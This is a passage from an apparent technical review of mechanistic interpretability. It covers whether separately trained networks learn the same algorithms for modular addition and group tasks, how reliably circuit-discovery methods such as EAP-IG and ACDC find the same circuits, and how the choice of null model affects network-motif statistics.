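The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero, where every token receives the same fixed attention, to ordinary learned attention. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm, with an abrupt change to the clock algorithm at higher attention strengths. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock algorithm. "One-layer transformers add with a clock" is therefore true only of some populations, and anyone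 who makes the claim has to specify both the attention strength and the width.

The comparison also covered only networks with nearly perfect circles, a restriction that is easier to miss. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers met this criterion, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. The finding that clocks and pizzas dominated therefore covers only the circular networks, which were a minority.

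### Representations or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five items, which mathematicians call S5. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine operations in seven different groups and proposed that all of them use one method. The network turns each operation into a matrix, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and gives each possible answer c the score

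trace of M(a) M(b) M(c⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is largest when c is the correct answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace equals 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

Most groups can be represented by several sets of matrices, which are built from basic sets called irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues used this fact to split universality into two claims. Weak universality requires only that networks follow the same principles, while strong universality requires the same features and circuits. They concluded that the weak claim holds because networks of two architectures used matrix representations in all seven groups. The strong claim failed on the group S5, where they trained networks with 50 seeds. Most often the networks learned two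 representations, but some learned more, and which ones they learned varied even when the training data and architecture were identical.

Any function on a group is a sum of parts that belong to its irreducible representations, so a researcher who looks for representations is bound to find them. The weak claim still has content because the networks used only a few representations when they could have used more. In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the embeddings could have used 120 dimensions but used only 17, exactly the number that two of the representations require.

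In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and concluded instead that the networks sort permutations into cosets, equal-sized blocks defined by a smaller group inside the main one. For example, one block contains every ordering of five items that puts item 5 first. A neuron for this block assigns each of the two input permutations one of the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Training tunes these values so that the two cancel exactly when the combined permutation falls in the block.

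The neuron outputs zero for negative totals as well as for totals of zero, so the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed. Together, the two give the absolute value of the total. If every neuron were changed to output an absolute value, the network should therefore do at least as well as before, even without retraining. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 networks, the already tiny error became smaller. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy from almost 100 per cent to zero, while reversing both did no damage, as the coset account also predicts.

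They argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. For example, the outputs correlate with the traces, but this would also happen if the network were counting how many blocks the true answer and a candidate answer share. They looked for the matrix multiplication itself and found it only in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers, 1 or −1.

The two accounts also give different circuit counts. Stander and colleagues found circuits for a ten-element subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, that appear under one representation in some training runs and under another in other runs. Labeling these circuits by representation gives two circuits, while labeling them by coset gives one. So at least some of the variation that counted against strong universality may come from the labels. The coset account has better experimental support because its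 supporters tested predictions that the matrix account does not make.

### One geometry, one abstract algorithm

In 2025 two papers from overlapping teams moved the description up a level and found agreement again. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues derive the disc that the clock and pizza designs share from a simple model of a neuron. Before its cut-off at zero, each first-layer neuron computes approximately

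cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ are the neuron's own settings for the two inputs. If φ = ψ, this expands to

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Every neuron with that frequency is then a mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of a point on the pizza's disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons are mixtures of four quantities, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which trace out a torus. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together flattens the torus into the disc, but no choice of phases produces the clock's circle.

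They checked this on one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had made public. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation within a group of neurons that shared a frequency. They then compared hundreds of networks by the distribution of where each neuron responds most strongly, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The two transformer designs were 0.03 apart, and each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the design that receives the two inputs side by side.

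The older distinction still shows up in gradient symmetricity, where the two designs are 0.78 apart, more than half the distance between either of them and the side-by-side network. Their first layers are nearly alike, but their outputs respond to the inputs differently. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contradict Zhong and colleagues on one factual point by concluding that the pure clock does not occur naturally. The rest of the disagreement is about which similarities should count. The geometric evidence of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues covers only one learning rate and one regularisation strength for each attention design, so it describes a fairly narrow population.

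McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) make a more abstract claim in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, here a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

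The theorem doesn't help with 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of numbers that are neighbours when one goes around the circle in steps of a fixed size, which depends on the frequency. Each neuron responds to one such run, and the overlap of many runs picks out the answer. They prove that m randomly chosen frequencies are enough if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

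where n is the modulus, ρ is the probability of success, and δm is the margin by which the right answer must beat every wrong one. With n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five frequencies will do. Earlier work on similar transformers had found between three and eight.

Under this claim, the number of frequencies should grow only logarithmically with the modulus, and it did in the networks they trained. In most settings they could also replace neurons with fitted sine waves without losing accuracy. But a network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59), so they had to restrict the prediction to networks with learned embeddings or more than one hidden layer.

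They are open about how they arrived at the definition. They had expected networks to use exact cosets whenever the modulus has factors, but the networks often learned only one frequency that fitted, along with others that did not, so they broadened "coset" to cover the others. This is a reasonable way to find a hypothesis, but the observations that prompted the broader definition can't also serve as evidence for it. That evidence has to come from the later predictions.

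By this point the question "do separately trained networks add in the same way?" has had nearly every possible answer:

| What has to match | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The individual weights | Networks almost never match |
| The frequencies or representations | The match depends on the seed |
| How the output responds to the inputs | Clocks and pizzas differ |
| The shape of first-layer activity | Transformers match, but the side-by-side network differs |
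| A torus or any flattened torus | All of these match |
| Approximate cosets that overlap at the answer | Nearly all match, with one hidden layer or several |
| The answers | All accurate networks match, by definition |

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Each of these comparisons began with someone's description of the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to do without one. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody could list all those networks, so they use samples. They alter parts of a network that do not affect the task, producing variants that should still work the same way. Then they check whether the network's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other network. Two networks are close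 if a linear transformation of one's activity reproduces the other's.

If both networks work in the same way, a network's own variant should be the closer one only about half the time. The score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds. Each round makes one comparison from each network's side, and s counts how often the network's own variant was closer. If it always is, s = 2n and the score is 0. If it is closer half the time, s = n and the score is 1.

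Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and built 100 networks for each algorithm, with widely varying numbers of layers and heads. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and sorters compared with duplicate-finders averaged 0.01. The method evidently detects more than architecture. But researchers still have to choose the level at which algorithms count as the same, because at a score of 0.43 the four sorting algorithms could count as one or as four, depending on the threshold.

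Their second test used real language models and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies but is weaker evidence than the first test. The models with different circuits also came from different families, so any other difference between GPT-2 and Pythia might have produced the low score. Separating these explanations would require two models from one family with different circuits, or models from two families with the same circuit. The method also needs a list of components that do not matter. In this test the list came from the earlier circuit studies, so any errors in those studies would affect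 the result.

### Too fine and too coarse

If two circuits are the same only when they have identical weights in identical places, no circuit recurs across models. A layer of 128 neurons can be put in about 10²¹⁵ different orders without changing what the network computes, so this definition would fail to match a network with a reshuffled copy of itself. Biologists have met the same difficulty. Trott cites a 2004 study by Prinz and colleagues on how similar neural activity can arise from different circuit parameters. A definition that required equal parameters would not count such circuits as the same. Neuroscientists can still generalise about types of cell because they compare function, timing, connections and gene expression instead.

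A standard that is too coarse is harder to notice than one that is too fine, because its results look like success. Sun and Toneva prove that if researchers may choose any level of abstraction, any two networks with the same outputs have equivalent interpretations. For example, if each network is drawn as a single box that takes in the question and gives out the answer, the two boxes are identical. Both networks are also legitimate simplifications of a third network that runs them side by side and averages their answers. This standard would count the clock and pizza algorithms as the same circuit, and likewise the sorter and the duplicate-finder.

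The definition of approximate cosets has nearly the same problem. McCracken and colleagues allow a run of neighbours to be as long as the whole circle. Every neuron responds only to numbers somewhere on the circle, so "neurons respond only on approximate cosets" would be true of every network. The neurons they describe respond to about half the circle, and a definition with that limit would exclude a great deal, since only about 3 in 100 trillion of the ways to choose 29 numbers out of 59 form an unbroken run for some step size. The theory does not depend on the looser definition, so a test of it should limit runs to about half the circle.

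A sensible definition lies between these extremes. It should apply to both a network and its reshuffled copy, or to neither. It should also exclude at least one network that performs the task well by other means. If nobody can name or build such a network, the definition may mean only "solves the task".

Several levels still remain, and the choice among them depends on what the claim is for. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires distinguishing pizzas from clocks, because only pizzas have trouble with opposite numbers. The difference doesn't matter for a tool that locates the first-layer neurons for each frequency. Evidence of universality at one level doesn't establish it at a finer one. For example, showing that all networks use approximate cosets doesn't show that an intervention designed for one network's frequencies will work on another's.

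### A claim that could turn out false

A testable claim can follow this pattern:

*In at least [share] of [population of models], training produces [components] that meet [criterion, with a threshold] and that the model needs for [task]. [A named alternative] performs the task but does not meet the criterion.*

A claim about modular addition might read as follows. The population is one-layer transformers with ordinary attention and 1,024 neurons, trained from random seeds on addition modulo 59, with a stated learning rate, until they make no errors. In at least 90 per cent of them, the first-layer neurons fall into groups by frequency, and two dimensions capture at least 95 per cent of the variation within every group. Removing these groups reduces accuracy to below 5 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for guessing. The named alternative is the side-by-side network, which also adds correctly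 but spreads its variation about equally over four dimensions, so two capture only about half.

The thresholds here are illustrative, and how many networks to train is a separate problem. But the researcher has to choose the criterion and the population before looking at the new networks. The claim does not mention particular frequencies, so it can still hold if different seeds produce different ones. If 30 out of 100 new networks have a torus, the claim is false, and the researcher cannot save it by arguing that a disc is a flattened torus. If the claim holds, it still does not cover networks that are narrower or have weaker attention. Zhong and colleagues found that both differences can change which algorithm a network learns, so anyone who wants to include such networks has to train some of them.

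## Checking that the circuit is reliably found in one model

Suppose a researcher has a precise claim about a circuit and looks for that circuit in two models. The discovery method returns a list of connections for each model, and the lists overlap by half. The models may differ, or the method may be so unreliable that two runs on the same model would have disagreed just as much. In the second case, the result isn't evidence of whether the models differ.

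Some arithmetic shows how large this effect can be. Researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index:

J = connections on both lists / connections on at least one list.

Suppose that a circuit has n connections and that each run finds a random fraction r of them, with no false finds. Two runs on the same model will have about r²n connections in common and (2r − r²)n in total, so

J = r / (2 − r).

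If a method finds 80 per cent of the circuit in every run, the overlap between runs on the same model is 0.67. Two models with identical circuits would also score about 0.67, so anyone who expected a perfect match to score 1 would wrongly conclude that the circuits differ.

### How attribution patching finds a circuit

Patching every connection in a model is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. The best-known shortcut is edge attribution patching, or EAP:

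1. Draw the model as a graph, usually with attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes.
2. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail that matters. The clean prompt might be "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should complete with a number above 73. The corrupted prompt has 1901 in place of 1973, so almost any number will do.
3. Choose a score L for the output, such as the probability of the numbers above 73 minus the probability of the rest.
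4. Run the model on both prompts and record the signal on every edge. For the clean prompt, also compute the gradient, which is how fast L changes as each signal changes.
5. Give each edge the score (corrupted signal − clean signal) × gradient.
6. Average the scores over many pairs of prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects.

Exact patching takes two runs for each edge on each prompt. The language model Pythia-1.4b has 80,581 edges when drawn this way, so 1,000 prompts would take about 160 million runs. EAP needs only a few runs per prompt, but it assumes that L changes at a constant rate.

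That assumption can fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose L rises by 1 for each unit of an edge's signal until the signal reaches 2, then stays flat. The signal is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would lower L by 2, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. A refinement called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. With five points, the signal might take the values 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the other two, so the score is −4 × 0.6 = −2.4, much closer to the true effect of −2.

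The researcher then checks the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour. This involves running the model with corrupted signals on every edge outside the circuit. One common measure is

circuit error = prompts where circuit and model give different answers / all prompts.

The result depends on which edges count as outside the circuit. Some studies let any component with at least one edge in the circuit send its clean signal along all its edges, including those the method rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with keeping only the selected edges, and found that it raised the accuracy of the tested edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

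### Formal tests of six published circuits

For several years, researchers reported faithfulness scores without a standard for how good a score had to be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposed statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits from transformers compiled from written programs, so the true circuits were known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models: the induction circuit, the GPT-2 circuit that works out who received the drink from John, a GPT-2 circuit for a greater-than task with years, and a circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python docstring (a comment describing a function).

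Three of the tests hold a circuit to an ideal standard, and each takes the ideal as its null hypothesis:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
- **Independence.** Once someone removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance. Shi and colleagues used a permutation test, which shuffles the pairing between the two sets of scores to show how much association chance would produce.
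- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, assumed that these were useless, and measured the effect of removing an edge from them. The null hypothesis is that removing a real edge does more damage than removing at least 90 per cent of the useless ones. A circuit fails if any edge clearly falls short, after a correction for testing many edges.

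| Circuit | Prompts where it beat the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Same performance | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Who received the drink | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main results count the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the useless ones. Among the circuits that failed on minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit without making it less faithful, and about a fifth of the edges of the GPT-2 circuit for the drink sentences. All four circuits still did better than random subnetworks in at least some comparisons.

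Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one when the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. The circuit passes if the data do not contradict that hypothesis, and small samples have little power to detect flaws. The induction data consisted of 40 passages of text, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real flaw.

These tests also evaluate a circuit that has already been found. They can show that the circuit is good, but not that it is the only good one or that another search would find it again.

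### Many perfect circuits in one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival circuits in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that made no errors. For each one, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

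They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even under intervention. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

The count of 85 probably overstates the number of different mechanisms, because a perfect circuit with a harmless extra connection counts as another perfect circuit. Many of the 85 may be near-copies. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate. If a discovery method picked one of the 85 at random, two runs on the same network would agree about 1 time in 85.

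The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which is some reason to hope that networks trained on many tasks have fewer alternative explanations. To test something closer to a real task, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. But those layers had only three neurons each, so this is still weak evidence about language models.

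### Repeating the search on language models

We can't list every circuit in a language model, but we can rerun the search to check whether it reliably finds the same one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) reran it on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the drink sentences, the greater-than task, and subject-verb agreement.

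The first test used exact patching in GPT-2 small, to separate variation in the model from errors introduced by edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster approximation. Under exact patching, an edge's effect varied considerably from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. Under EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to a quantity that was already variable.

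They then reran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts. A bootstrap sample has as many prompts as the original dataset, drawn from it at random with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37 per cent do not appear. They also reran it on new datasets from the same source and on paraphrased prompts.

| What changed between runs | Mean overlap (Jaccard) | Mean circuit error |
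|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.561 means each shares about 72 per cent of its edges with the other. Bootstrap samples gave less stable circuits than new datasets, which is odd because in theory the two should vary by about the same amount. Whatever the reason, a stability figure means little without a description of how the researcher produced the repeats. The circuits from bootstrap samples also disagreed with the full model on 44 per cent of prompts, so part of the instability may come from searches that never found a good circuit.

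Changing the settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared two greater-than circuits found by EAP-IG. One search summed the scores and the other took their median, and they also differed in what they substituted for a patched signal. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and an overlap of 0.086, which means they shared only three edges. Both had a circuit error of about 0.2, so neither was clearly worse. The overlap was as low as 0.071 for the drink sentences, but those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so they were not worth comparing.

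Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. The average in their own experiments was well below that. They also distinguish instability from the existence of several valid circuits. More prompts or a better approximation might fix instability, but if several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well, no amount of data will help researchers choose between them.

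### Stable circuits that are not about the task

A stable circuit may have little to do with the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covers six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest EAP-IG scores. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that were in this top 10 per cent for at least half the prompts. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes, and once with individual neurons from the MLP blocks.

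They measured consistency by how much of a typical prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they removed the task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other tasks, and compared the damage:

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit.

| Nodes | Consistency across prompts (median) | Specificity gap |
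|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

When circuits are made of whole components, removing the Boolean logic circuit would typically hurt addition about as much as removing the addition circuit. Individual neurons are far more specific to their task, but few of them recur across prompts. Chance does not explain those few, because if each prompt selected a random 10 per cent of neurons, practically none would be selected for half of 1,000 prompts. A smaller experiment with sparse autoencoder features, in one model, gave similar results to those for neurons.

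A match between whole components in different models is weak evidence that a circuit recurs across them. A match between neurons would be stronger evidence, but it would be hard to find even if the models worked in the same way.

The choice of discovery method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The researchers repeated the analysis with relevance patching, which replaces EAP's gradient with a different signal. At the component level, the two methods' circuits for the same task in the same model overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. If one team used EAP-IG on one model and another used relevance patching on a second, they would probably find very different circuits even if the models were identical.

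### Different edges, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts while keeping the task the same. They tested five sizes of Pythia on a copying task, in which the model should predict D after seeing a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They found circuits with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. With three independent sets of prompts per condition for each model, this gave 75 circuits.

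In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different sets of prompts within the same band overlapped by only 0.385, and circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.366. Without the within-band figure, the low overlap between bands would look like evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different means. The gap between within-band and cross-band overlap was small in all five models, from 0.013 to 0.032, although it was statistically distinguishable from zero.

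They then tested whether the differing edges had different functions. Starting from the edges common to all five conditions, they added the edges found for only one band and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent as large as the gain on that band, whereas specialised edges should have helped mainly with their own band. Swapping internal activity between bands also left the computation almost intact in every model except the smallest, which was already poor at the task.

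Edges kept a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, on their own band. This advantage disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced missing signals with zeros, but doing so reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which would make any advantage hard to detect. There is good evidence that frequency changes the selected edges far more than it changes the computation, but it doesn't rule out slight specialisation or specialisation within components. A more limited replication with subject–verb agreement also found that edges transferred well between bands.

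A finding that two circuits do not differ is convincing only if the method would have detected a real difference. The researchers tested this by training small transformers to follow two rules, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and recalling an answer memorised in training. The first token indicated which rule to use. In six of the models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, and circuits for different rules by 0.211. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small models where the difference is stark.

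### Setting a ceiling and a floor

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to compare circuits across models:

1. Fix the definition of the circuit, the discovery method and a minimum standard of faithfulness. Test faithfulness with only the selected edges intact, and discard circuits that fall short.
2. Repeat the search many times on each model, with bootstrap samples, new prompts and paraphrases.
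3. Repeat it with other reasonable settings and at least one other method.
4. Take the average overlap between repeats on the same model as the ceiling for the overlap between models.
5. Run the same search on unrelated tasks, and take their overlap with the circuit as the floor.
6. Report the overlap between models alongside the ceiling and the floor, with the spread of each.

The ceiling should come from repeated searches that vary in the same ways as the searches being compared. If the researcher used the same method but new prompts for each model, the ceiling should come from repeats with new prompts. If the two circuits came from different methods, the ceiling has to come from a comparison between those methods. For the component-level circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the ceiling would then be 0.23, well below the 0.56 overlap between different tasks under EAP-IG, so researchers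 could not use overlap to test universality.

The overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks is a stricter baseline than the overlap between random sets of components. Two random sets, each containing a tenth of a model's components, would overlap by about 0.05. An overlap of 0.50 is well above that, but below the 0.56 that circuits for two different tasks can reach because they use the same general-purpose components.

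Models can also have different ceilings. Under the simple assumptions of random misses and no false finds, the ceiling for comparing two models is the harmonic mean of their own ceilings. If repeats overlap by 0.55 in one model and 0.95 in the other, then two identical circuits would overlap by

2 / (1/0.55 + 1/0.95) ≈ 0.70.

Now consider an invented example in which a circuit overlaps by 0.50 between two models. In the first case the search is unreliable and both models have a ceiling of 0.55. In the second it is reliable and both have a ceiling of 0.95. The floor is 0.20 in each case. The position of the result between floor and ceiling is

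(overlap between models − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Under the same simple assumptions, we can also estimate how much the two true circuits have in common. If they are equally large and share a fraction f of their edges, the expected overlap is fr / (2 − fr). We can calculate r from the ceiling, then use r and the overlap between models to calculate f.

| Invented example | Unreliable search | Reliable search |
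|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Overlap between models | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Position between floor and ceiling | 86% | 40% |
| Estimated share of edges in common | 94% | 68% |

With the unreliable search, the circuits found in the two models are nearly as similar as those found in repeated searches of one model, so the data give little reason to think that the models' circuits differ. With the reliable search, about a third of each circuit seems to be absent from the other model, which would contradict a claim that the two have the same edges. The estimates in the last row are rough because real searches do return false edges and tend to miss the same weak edges repeatedly.

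The search's unreliability doesn't show that the circuits are the same. In the bootstrap experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the standard deviation of the overlap was about a third of its mean. A similar spread around 0.55 would run from about 0.37 to 0.73, so a considerable difference between the models could go unnoticed. If the floor were 0.45 instead of 0.20, the scale would be only 0.10 wide, and the result would be useless.

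A method can have a high ceiling and still find the wrong circuit. For example, a method that always selected the largest MLP blocks would return the same circuit on every run. Two models may also compute the answer the same way even when their overlap is well below the ceiling, because each may have several valid circuits and a consistent search may find a different one in each. To find out whether the computations differ, researchers have to test what the differing edges do, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their frequency bands.

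When the ceiling is low, the best remedy is to combine repeated runs before comparing models. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping only the edges selected in most runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The researcher should combine each model's runs separately, since choosing edges because they appear in both models would guarantee an overlap. The researcher then has to measure the ceiling again by splitting one model's runs into separate batches and comparing the combined circuit from each batch.

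## Choosing the null model

Using circuits for unrelated tasks as the baseline, instead of random sets of components, is a choice of null model. Any claim that a circuit or wiring pattern is too common to be due to chance depends on such a choice, even if it is unstated.

These are the main options:

| Null model | What it holds fixed | What rejecting it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
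| Random wiring | The numbers of nodes and connections | The wiring is not uniformly random | Hubs, layers, distance and nearly everything else |
| Same degrees | Also each node's in-degree and out-degree | Hubs alone do not explain the result | Layer order, modules, distance |
| Same degrees and layer order | Also the rule that connections run forward | Hubs and forward flow do not explain it | The mix of short and long connections |
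| Same connection lengths | Also how many connections span one layer, two layers and so on | That mix does not explain it either | Modules, and the method that selected the connections |
| Matched random components | The number of components taken from each layer | These components differ from others in the same layers | Whether training produced the difference |
| Untrained network | The architecture, the inputs and the method of analysis | Training made a difference | Which aspect of training did so |
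| Network trained on scrambled data or another task | Also the training procedure | The original data or task made a difference | Shared ancestry among the models |

Each null model from random wiring to connection lengths adds a constraint to the one above it. Rejecting a stricter null rules out more explanations, but a stricter null doesn't always give a lower z-score, because constraints also reduce the variation among the randomised copies. The null models in the last three rows randomise the choice of components or what the network has learned, rather than the wiring.

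The wiring nulls apply only when some possible connections are missing. In a full transformer, every component can feed every later one, so there is nothing to rewire. The nulls become relevant once someone has pruned a network, trained it to be sparse or drawn a circuit, but then the pruning or drawing method may itself have caused the pattern.

### Hubs, modules and two-way connections

Rejecting a null model of uniformly random wiring tells us very little, because hardly anyone believes that real networks are wired that way. It can also mislead. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) studies artificial networks based on biological wiring diagrams. The biological wiring seemed to have an advantage over random wiring, but the comparison changed substantially once the researchers removed a confound in how they had initialised the networks and used a null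 that kept every node's degrees.

Keeping the degrees fixed, as Milo and colleagues did, accounts for hubs, but other artefacts can remain. Fretter catalogued these in *Impact of Motif Content on Dynamic Function of Complex Networks* (2011), joint work with Moritz Beber and others that also appeared as an article, *Artifacts in statistical analyses of network motifs* (Beber et al., 2012). Fretter, Beber and their colleagues built networks that were random except for one known property, then counted motifs in the usual way. Since these networks contain nothing else to find, a suitable null model should give z-scores near zero, and any large score is an artefact.

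One of their networks had 400 nodes and 1,600 connections in four modules, with only 8 per cent of the connections between modules. Ordinary edge switching produced a clear profile of over- and under-represented patterns. When they switched connections within and between modules separately, the profile disappeared.

This follows from the counting argument for the geometric networks. A random network with k outgoing connections per node has about k³ feed-forward loops, whatever its size. With k = 4, an unstructured network of 400 nodes should have about 64 loops. Four isolated modules of 100 nodes would have about 64 each, or 256 in total. The connections between modules reduce this to about 200, which is still three times the number expected under edge switching.

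Two-way connections cause similar trouble. If a network has unusually many of them and the switching procedure treats each as two separate arrows, the randomised copies lose most of them, which distorts the z-scores. Layers also cause trouble. In another test, Fretter generated 1,000 networks with 20 input nodes, 50 middle nodes and 20 output nodes, and no direct connections from input to output. Edge switching created such connections, and the motif profile was no longer flat. The profile became flat again when the procedure forbade direct connections from input to output.

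Chen, Matejek and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks* that combinatorial artefacts can make comparisons with a null model misleading. But "artefact" may be too dismissive a word for some of these effects, because modules are a real property of a network. Fretter acknowledges that the boundary between an artefact and a relevant result is often ambiguous. It is still a mistake to explain the extra loops by their function when modules would have produced them anyway.

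### Networks that only run forward

Fretter gives artificial neural networks as a clear example of layered networks. In these networks, the direction of the connections matters even more than the missing ones. Suppose every connection in a circuit graph runs from an earlier layer to a later one, and the graph contains 400 closed triangles, no two of which share a connection. All 400 must be feed-forward loops, because a cycle would need a connection that runs backward.

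Now suppose the researcher uses a null model that keeps the triangles but gives every connection a random direction. As in the worm, six of the eight possible arrangements are feed-forward loops, so the null model gives

mean = 400 × 6/8 = 300,

standard deviation = √(400 × 6/8 × 2/8) ≈ 8.7,

z = (400 − 300) / 8.7 ≈ 11.5.

This calculation doesn't depend on learning, so the graph would score 11.5 even if it came from an untrained network. For n such triangles the formula simplifies to z = √(n/3), so larger graphs look more significant just because they are larger. A graph with 10,000 such triangles would score about 58.

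If the null model keeps the forward direction as well, every randomised copy also has 400 feed-forward loops. The standard deviation is then zero, and the z-score is 0/0, which is undefined. This is the right result, because the loop count adds no information once we know that a graph runs forward and has 400 triangles. To find out whether 400 triangles is a lot, we have to rewire the graph.

Ordinary edge switching does not account for layers. If it swaps the targets of a connection from layer 1 to layer 2 and a connection from layer 5 to layer 6, it produces a connection from layer 1 to layer 6 and one from layer 5 back to layer 2. The swap preserves every node's degrees, but no feed-forward network could contain the backward connection.

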